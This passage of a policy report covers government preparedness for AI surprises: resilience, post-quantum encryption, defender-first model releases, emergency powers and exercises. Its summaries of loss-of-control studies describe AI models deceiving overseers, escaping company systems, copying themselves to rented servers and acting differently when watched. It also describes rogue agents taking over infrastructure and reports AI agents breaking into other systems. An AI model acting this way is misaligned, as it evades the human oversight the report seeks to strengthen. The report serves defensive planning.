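For some of these, a government can pay for a small first step and postpone the rest. Suppose a system for cutting off dangerous AI agents would cost $100 million and take three years to build. A $5 million design study would shorten that to one year. If the government builds the system only when a chosen indicator appears, and the indicator has a 20 percent chance of appearing in the next decade, the expected cost is

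5 + 0.20 × 100 = 25,

or $25 million instead of $100 million. The 20 percent has to include false alarms, which also lead to construction. The saving is worthwhile only if the indicator appears at least a year before the danger. If the government expects less warning than that, it has to decide now whether to pay the full $100 million.

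## Reducing harm before a breakthrough arrives

If a warning will come too late to build protections, they have to be in place beforehand. A government can make society more resilient to harmful uses of AI, develop protective technology early, encourage companies to give defenders their best models first, or try to slow AI development. Resilience helps in almost any surprise, while giving defenders a new model first helps only against dangers that the model can help them find.

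### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use does some initial damage, and larger losses follow. Efforts to control the most advanced AI mostly target development and spread, for example by training models to refuse requests. Such control gets harder as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

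Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more work on the later links in the chain. Society can *avoid* harmful use by making it difficult or costly, *defend* against the initial damage, and *remedy* the harm that follows. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can keep staff contact details private, train people to recognise such emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals.

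The same scheme works in other fields.

| Field | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Countries cooperate to trace and prosecute attackers | AI finds and repairs flaws, and companies share warnings | Insurers or governments compensate victims |
| Disease | DNA suppliers check orders and customers | Clean indoor air and good masks slow the spread | Laboratories quickly produce tests and vaccines |
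| Power and water | Operators limit which controls an AI agent can reach | Software caps how many changes an agent can make per hour | Crews practise restarting the grid and running plants by hand |

These measures work in sequence, so none of them has to be excellent. If avoidance stops half of all attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedies halve the losses from those that succeed, an eighth of the original harm remains. The measures may fail together, though, since an attack that shuts down the network could also shut down the system for sharing warnings.

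Bernardi and colleagues list measures to help people think of options, and don't claim that any particular one works. They cite the declines in smoking and pedestrian accidents in Britain as evidence that societies adapt to dangers. But countries took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood, and they may not have that long with AI.

Slowing a disease can be valuable even if nothing stops it. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and better air filtration and masks halve that number. In the tenth round of infection, one original case leads to

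1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

new cases instead of 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000. If each round takes five days, the country has gained most of two months in which to develop a test. The halving is only an assumption, and it requires installing the filters before the outbreak. They cost money even if no pandemic comes, but they also reduce ordinary illness, so they come close to being a no-regret measure.

### Lessons from civil defence and counter-terrorism

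In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and too fast for anyone to intervene. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Estimates put the cost at about $13 billion. AI did not cause the failure, but an AI accident could spread through the same kinds of connections.

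Many of Jackson's measures are simple. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour. If the agent goes wrong overnight and places 1,000 orders an hour for eight hours, the company has 8,000 mistakes to undo. A limit of ten an hour would reduce that to 80. Someone who lets an agent manage their money can keep some in an account the agent cannot reach. A power company can keep the equipment and skills it needs to run without AI. These measures work whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign state or a malfunctioning agent, so nobody has to identify it first.

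Jackson gives no costs, but a company can estimate what a measure is worth to it. Suppose an outage costs a water company $2 million a day, and running its plants by hand would shorten the outage from ten days to four, saving $12 million. If such an outage has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the manual backup is worth up to $600,000 a year. The company would probably leave out its customers' losses, which is an argument for a public subsidy or a legal requirement.

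Jackson takes several ideas from American preparations for nuclear war and terrorism. During the Cold War and after September 11, the US government treated household preparedness as part of national defence. After the attacks, it also asked the public to report suspicious behaviour, shared warnings with whole industries and helped insurers cover losses too large for them to bear alone. Jackson suggests equivalents for AI, including a line for the public to report misbehaving systems.

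These precedents are more useful as a source of ideas than as proof that the ideas work. No nuclear attack tested American civil defence, and Jackson acknowledges that the public's reports about terrorism were of limited accuracy and value. With AI, as with terrorism, a company may not pay for protection if a careless supplier can still bring it down. To address this, businesses can agree on common standards, or a government can impose them.

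Jackson also makes the more unusual claim that resilience could help a country overtake the leader in AI. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and accidents costing 90, for a net gain of 10. A rival gets the same AI five years later but keeps its accident costs 5 percent lower, at 85.5, and so gains 14.5 a year. The rival's total gain overtakes the leader's about 16 years after the leader began. The result depends on assuming that neither country's costs change and that the leader's accidents do not hurt the rival while it waits. Jackson's 5 percent figure is also illustrative, since nobody has measured how much resilience reduces the cost of AI accidents.

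### Building defences first

*Differential technology development*, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and, where possible, holding back dangerous ones until the protection is ready. Timing matters because, for example, a vaccine that is ready before an epidemic saves far more people than the same vaccine a year later. A government can carry out part of this strategy by changing which research it funds. It needs some idea of what the danger will be, but it doesn't need to know when the danger will arrive.

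One objection is that many technologies can both protect people and endanger them. A model that finds security flaws in a system helps both the system's owner and anyone who wants to break in. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder terrorists, but also students and scientists who fight disease.

This objection is much weaker for technologies that are hard to misuse, such as air filters and programming languages that prevent common memory errors. When a technology helps attackers and defenders equally, the planner can still influence who gets it first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain an advantage if frontier models find and fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

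How much defenders gain depends on how thorough they are. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker with AI would find each remaining flaw with a probability of 50 percent. If the owner fixes 90 of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the other ten is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent.

If the owner fixes 99, the attacker's chance falls to 50 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. Real attackers often need to exploit several flaws in a row, so partial repairs help more than in this example, but an owner who fixes only 90 percent of the flaws may still have gained very little.

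### Replacing encryption before it breaks

Encryption is a rare case in which governments are replacing a technology before anyone can exploit its weakness. They want to replace RSA and elliptic-curve methods because a large quantum computer could solve the problems these rely on, which are factoring for RSA and a related problem for elliptic curves. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published three replacements, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for digital signatures. The key-agreement method and one of the signature methods use problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

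NIST's draft timetable from November 2024 discourages the most common versions of the old methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to identify by 2028 what they must replace, replace the most important parts by 2031 and finish by 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems.

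Progress has been fastest where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used the new key agreement. Most users didn't have to do anything because browser makers had updated their products. Digital signatures had hardly begun to change, and equipment in factories and power stations will probably take much longer.

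Key agreement is more urgent because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. If a hospital takes five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for 20 years, records it sends just before it finishes must stay secret until year 25. If someone finds a way to break the old encryption in year 15, recorded messages would be exposed while they still need to be secret, even though the hospital finished the replacement ten years earlier.

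The new methods would also protect against a mathematical shortcut for factoring, because they do not use factoring. They would not help if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems. A similar failure happened in 2022, when two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core.

Some systems therefore combine old and new encryption so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 2 percent chance of falling to a mathematical discovery, and the two are independent, the chance that both fall is only 0.04 percent. But AI good enough at mathematics to break one would be more likely to break the other. If the second has a 25 percent chance of falling once the first has, the chance that both fall is 0.5 percent, a quarter of the risk of using either one alone.

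An organisation can also design its systems so that it can change encryption methods quickly. This would protect it if any method failed, including a new one, as long as a replacement existed. A bank that could switch in six months instead of three years would need much less warning, but switching would not protect messages that an attacker had already recorded.

### Giving defenders the model first

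In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. This figure counts all the flaws they found, whether or not they have been fixed. The clearest evidence of repairs comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

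Software that volunteers maintain did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

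Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* counts 97 patches at that point, for flaws of every severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the later totals from Anthropic's public register.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 23,019 | 97 |
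| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 |

The last two rows show almost 12,000 new findings and only 15 new repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings. By October, staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. The company then offered maintainers a tool to check findings themselves, which moved some of the work onto maintainers who were already overloaded. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet decided on nine.

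The register appears to cover only open-source software, so it omits what partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own code, and Anthropic says the register probably misses some repairs as well. The security company VulnCheck therefore goes too far when it calls the record a staggering failure. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but one would also expect few attacks if the repairs had worked.

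The criticism of the repair rate is harder to answer. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the register listed 5,276 flaws in November, and maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of them. Companies can repair their own code much faster. Anthropic says its customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Who was left out

A hospital or small water company could not use Mythos Preview to search its own systems, and had to wait for its suppliers to release patches. In April, IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that the number of patches would probably overwhelm security teams. Some sceptics thought calling the model too dangerous to release was a marketing strategy.

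Organisations left out of the controlled release may even have been at greater risk for a while. Jim Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, points out in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that attackers can study a patch to learn how to exploit the flaw it repairs. A large bank might install the patch within days, while a small clinic might take months. Controlled release therefore protects the public only if organisations outside the group can install patches quickly, and some of them will need money and staff to do so.

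Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met the company's security requirements. Anthropic, a private company, was still deciding who would be protected first. A government could reasonably ask for a say in that choice, since a company may favour its large customers over a rural water supplier.

### How long the head start lasts

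A rival can end the head start at any time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similarly large jump in cyber ability in the same month as Mythos Preview. The next threat is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. Once the model is released, the developer can't withdraw it or ban people who misuse it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This estimate counts an open model as caught up once its score is statistically compatible with the closed model's. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures exclude models that companies have not released, so the real gap may be longer.

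The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

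Four to seven months after April 7, when Anthropic announced the project, falls between early August and early November 2026. By then, the first partners would have had that whole period to make repairs, and the organisations that joined in June would have had about two to five months. Everyone else would have had no time with the model unless Anthropic released it more widely first.

But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. A joint assessment with the institute's American counterpart in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that it was still the best open-weight model yet at such tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Planners should assume they have four months and not count on more.

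Cost matters as well as ability, because an attacker can afford many more attempts once a cheap model is good enough. AISI estimated that one attempt at its long attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

### Slowing development

Slower AI development would give society more time for all the other measures and would delay even dangers that nobody has thought of. To slow it down, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its competitors did.

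The US administration refused to slow down. President Trump said that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Companies have paused some of their own work, but a company that stops alone risks losing its lead. If it is three months ahead and pauses for six, it ends up three months behind, and a competitor that may be less careful then has the most capable model.

The same reasoning applies to countries, and it is the strongest argument against slowing down. An American pause would not protect anyone from a Chinese model, and a less cautious government might gain a military advantage. Supporters of a slower pace can answer that this is a reason for an agreement, which would need inspections, since each side might prefer to slow down if it could be sure that the other would too.

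A pause could also make the next jump larger. If companies stopped training for six months but their computing power kept growing fourfold a year, the first model after the pause could use twice as much computing power as the last one before it. An agreement could prevent this by limiting chips as well, though that would cost more and face more opposition. Delaying only a model's release avoids the problem but doesn't reduce the risk of accidents inside the company.

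The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Between September and November, maintainers of open-source software fixed 15 of the flaws on Anthropic's register in 55 days. At that rate, they would fix about 25 more during a 90-day delay, leaving some 5,000 unfixed. At the rate Anthropic reported for companies patching their own code, the same delay would allow about 9,000 fixes. A government that obtains a delay should therefore also pay programmers to help the volunteer maintainers.

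## Emergency plans, legal powers and exercises

Some AI surprises will get past every protection or arrive before protections exist. Officials may then have only hours to act on a single report that could be wrong. They will do better if they already know who receives such reports, who is in charge and what they can legally do.

### The first hours and weeks

Suppose an AI company phones the government on a Friday afternoon. Its latest model has been on sale for two months, and hospitals, banks and millions of private customers use it. An employee has just found that the model can take over the software that runs water treatment plants if requests are worded in a certain way. The company's tests missed this, and nobody knows whether an outsider has found it too.

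| When | What has to happen | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A duty officer who understands the report takes the call, and one agency takes charge | The office is closed, or each agency expects another to lead |
| First 12 hours | Government specialists try to reproduce the result | They have no access to the model, or no realistic copy of a plant's controls |
| First 12 hours | The company restricts the model, voluntarily or under an order | No law fits, or the company can only switch off the whole model |
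| First day | Officials warn water companies and other governments | Nobody has a current list of whom to call |
| First week | Officials inform the public and search the company's records for earlier misuse | Agencies contradict each other |
| Later weeks | Water companies repair their systems, and officials decide when to lift the restriction | Nobody has agreed on what counts as safe |

Specialists with the right equipment can quickly confirm that a reported attack works. If the attack succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success. Ten failures would be less informative, because the testers might have set up the attack wrongly.

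The government need not wait for the result. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the report is right, and that if it is, each hour of open access carries a 1 percent chance of an attack costing $4 billion. Waiting then costs, on average,

0.30 × 0.01 × $4 billion = $12 million an hour.

If switching off the model costs its users $5 million an hour, the company should switch it off while the tests continue, as it should at any probability above 12.5 percent. If the company could block only requests about industrial controls, at a cost of $1 million an hour, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. Governments should therefore ask developers to build ways of disabling part of a model before anyone needs them.

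The company knows its model best but also has the most to lose from a shutdown, so the lead agency needs its own technical staff. Water companies need enough detail to disconnect the right equipment, while the public mainly needs to know whether the water is safe. If the company had released the model's weights for anyone to download, no order could recall them, and responders would have to focus almost entirely on protecting the plants.

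### Studies of government readiness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could handle AI emergencies. It describes three in detail: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it considers how the government would detect the threat, what it could do and where the gaps were.

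In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest it may soon be able to deceive its overseers and escape the company's systems, but the company carries on because it fears a less cautious competitor. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

This is why several of the ten recommendations concern getting information out of companies. Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and place inspectors inside companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants. They also call for a permanent emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. The government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

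No officials took part in the scenarios, so the study can reveal missing arrangements but not how people would behave under pressure. It also relies on assumptions about AI that its researchers call plausible but not certain. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. For example, outside assessors now work at OpenAI, though on the company's terms. But there is still no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency planning.

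RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and they found no clear threshold at which it should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate, and governments have no common way of analysing the risk. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests, but a model may behave differently when people are using it. Firewalls and malware scanners are necessary but may not contain an AI system that has already gained control of substantial resources.

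Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. Without a shared definition, if an agent copies itself to a rented server but stops when told to, one agency could classify this as a loss of control and another as a minor security breach, and they would call different people.

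Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. An emergency plan can't restore control in the impossible cases, so he wants governments to invest immediately in resilience that limits what an AI system could attack. The distinction helps with budgeting but is harder to apply during a crisis, because officials may not know which kind of incident they face until they have tried to regain control.

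### What happened when people rehearsed

The most detailed published results come from four exercises that RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants played senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The members of the fourth group were all current or former officials.

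Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks happened around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through the world's computers and had started taking over factories.

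Discussion in all four groups got stuck on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, which a government could hardly seek while also acting against China.

The other main difficulty was shutting down the most dangerous machines. Players didn't know which ones those were, where they were in use or whether the government could disable them. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was too broad to help them decide what to unplug first. They also lacked estimates of the economic damage their measures would do. After learning the cause, they wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate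 with them.

The question of who was responsible stalled the discussion, but the players found some measures that made sense whatever the answer. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can plan these measures in advance.

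The result about attribution is less surprising given that the designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn. The exercise is better evidence that the possible responses conflict with one another. The designers also emphasised loss of control. All the players took government roles, so nobody represented the AI companies whose expertise the players said they needed. A real company might have refused to help, or already had the answer.

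A real incident may also take longer to explain than the one in the exercise. The players received a confirmed explanation after one week, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link it to its own agents.

### Powers that bind

A government can always ask a company to restrict a model. Whether it can insist depends on where it is.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
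|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and require its developer to reduce risks or withdraw it | The procedure is better suited to an investigation than to a weekend emergency |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology | Lawyers doubt that this covers the mere use of a model |
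| US emergency economic powers | The president can block transactions after declaring a national emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| US procurement rules | Departments can refuse to buy or use a company's products | Other customers can go on using them |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency | A developer abroad may be out of reach |

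The Commission's powers are the clearest because legislators wrote them for these models. They came into force in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern, and developers have a right to be heard before it fines them. In the water example, a phone call would probably work faster than using these powers.

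The United States has no equivalent federal law, but in June 2026 it acted quickly without one. On June 12 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

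Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Those laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, and the order stretched them to cover people who only use a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. The government withdrew it on June 30, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

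So a power designed for something else took two models off the market for 18 days. It was also a poor fit, because an order against foreigners' access doesn't stop an American attacker. Americans lost access in this case only because Anthropic went further than the order required. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now have to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A narrower power, such as one to disable a specified function for everyone, would have suited the water emergency better.

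Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The government had also used its procurement powers against the company in March, when the Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Such a label can cost a company defence business, but it doesn't change what its models can do for other users.

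Britain has no law written for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which includes disruption of the water supply in its definition of an emergency. Parliament must approve regulations made under the Act within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody has much experience of applying them, especially to software running in another country.

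Britain has done more to check its general readiness. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the state's emergency response capabilities, and a red team challenged the results for the first time, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The assessment should help more with the water plants than with the model.

### Promises that don't

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to have no legal force.

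The accord might still help in an emergency. A company that has promised to assess its models will find it harder to explain why it knew nothing, and its staff may already have someone to call. But if the company in the water example refused to restrict its model, officials could not use the accord to compel it.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be around February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. Its charter reportedly also proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches (Hindustan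 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

Clayton has pointed to finance as a model because American financial regulators worked with the industry to develop ways of managing risk. But banks cooperate with regulators that can punish them, and El Cronista found no sign that the new group can enforce the accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly told CNN that the initiative had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

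### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent's accidental break-in at a foreign hospital can look like a hostile act. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, shortly after their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the channel but don't define an incident.

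In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both governments were still working on the channel. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes him as saying that each side would be able to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

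Neither government has explained what would trigger a call. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

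Triolo adds that each government first needs technical staff to handle the messages and a domestic system for its companies to report incidents. The US government learned of OpenAI's agents in a Medicare portal 84 days after the event, so it could not have told Beijing any sooner, even with a perfect connection.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so future officials may have trouble establishing what the two men agreed to. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for coordination on AI safety risks and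 for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Earlier hotlines have had mixed success. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two governments used it to explain the movements of their fleets in the Mediterranean. This reduced the chance that either side would mistake the other's precautions for an attack, though it did not end the war.

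The United States has had more trouble getting Chinese officials to answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had set up a telephone link about 15 years earlier.

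A warning also has to reach the right person. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who briefly took the rocket for a possible American missile. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, partly solve this problem. Their staff regularly exchange ordinary notices, for example of missile tests, so they practise the procedure when nothing is wrong. A channel for warnings about AI could work the same way if each side regularly reported minor incidents and sent test messages.

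Other countries also need emergency arrangements for AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests using institutions that can act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

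### Keeping a plan ready

A plan starts to go out of date as soon as it is written. If one in forty people on a contact list changes jobs each month, about 46 percent of the entries will be wrong after two years. The US Navy faced a broader version of this problem because it could not know which new weapon or tactic would surprise it. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013) proposed that the naval forces run a continuous six-phase process.

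| Phase in the naval study | What an AI emergency office could do |
|---|---|
| Scanning and awareness | Follow indicators and talk to researchers |
| Assessing surprise | Test whether the water trick works, and on which equipment |
| Priorities and options | Compare a partial restriction with a full shutdown |
| Resources and transition | Find the money, and agree which agency takes over the work |
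| Implementation and fielding | Install the repairs and the off switches |
| Force response | Act in a real emergency, with people who have rehearsed |

The committee distinguished between surprises that develop over years, which the forces know about but may not have prepared for, and those that leave only hours to months to respond. The cycle works best for the slower kind. The committee acknowledged that scanning for threats and ranking them does not help with a true "black swan", so it relied on resilience for those. It recommended adding unexpected events to ordinary training so that crews would become more resourceful and learn that most surprises have a workaround.

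The committee also found that nobody in the naval forces was clearly responsible for surprise. It considered eight places to put an office and preferred to extend an existing one, because a new one seemed unrealistic when money was short. Simply telling the Navy to think harder about surprise would not work. The programmes it admired had support from senior leaders, independence, steady funding and a particular mission. But these were a handful of successes, and the committee doesn't seem to have checked whether failed programmes had the same features, so the list is only a set of sensible suggestions.

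By that standard, the Super Intelligence Force is an uncertain start. It has very senior support, but its four leaders already run other organisations or programmes. It was also due to write a report, which is a different job from responding to emergencies outside office hours.

### When plans and powers do harm

An untested plan can be worse than an acknowledged gap if ministers believe it makes them ready. A cheap test is to telephone the duty officer without warning, describe the water emergency and time how long it takes to reach someone who can decide what to do. Larger exercises should include the company, because its lawyers may dispute an order that the government's planners assumed it would obey.

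Exercises can also simply confirm what their designers already believed. RAND told its players to assume that technology and politics had hardly changed, and all four groups faced the same rogue agents. Repeating one scenario shows whether different people react to it similarly, but it can't reveal needs that the scenario leaves out. Someone outside the planning team should write at least some of the scenarios. One scenario should be a false alarm, in which the best decision is to lift a restriction early.

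Emergency powers carry a more serious danger, because the people who declare an emergency often gain authority from it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, kept extending it for two years, and then put versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A government could be especially tempted to misuse a power to switch off AI models, since it could target a company that criticises it or a tool its opponents rely on.

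The June order shows why secrecy makes this worse. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic in March, so outsiders had reason to ask whether the order was really about security, but they couldn't check without being able to read it. This isn't evidence of abuse. However, an honest government would have had the same trouble proving its good faith.

A law can let officials act at once and make their order expire unless a judge extends it. This would avoid much of the delay behind the usual objection to safeguards, that courts and parliaments are too slow for an emergency. At $5 million an hour, the rate in the water example, a mistaken shutdown would cost $360 million if it lasted 72 hours and about $2.2 billion if it lasted 18 days, like the June order. The law could also require the government to publish its reasons once the immediate danger has passed.

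### Reviewing a surprise afterwards

The review begins during the emergency, when somebody has to save the messages, test results and drafts that busy people would otherwise delete. If 40 hours passed between the company's call about the water plants and the restriction on its model, reviewers can use these records to divide that delay into steps.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Finding a duty officer who understood the report | 2 |
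| Reproducing the result | 9 |
| Agreeing which law applied | 24 |
| Changing the model | 5 |

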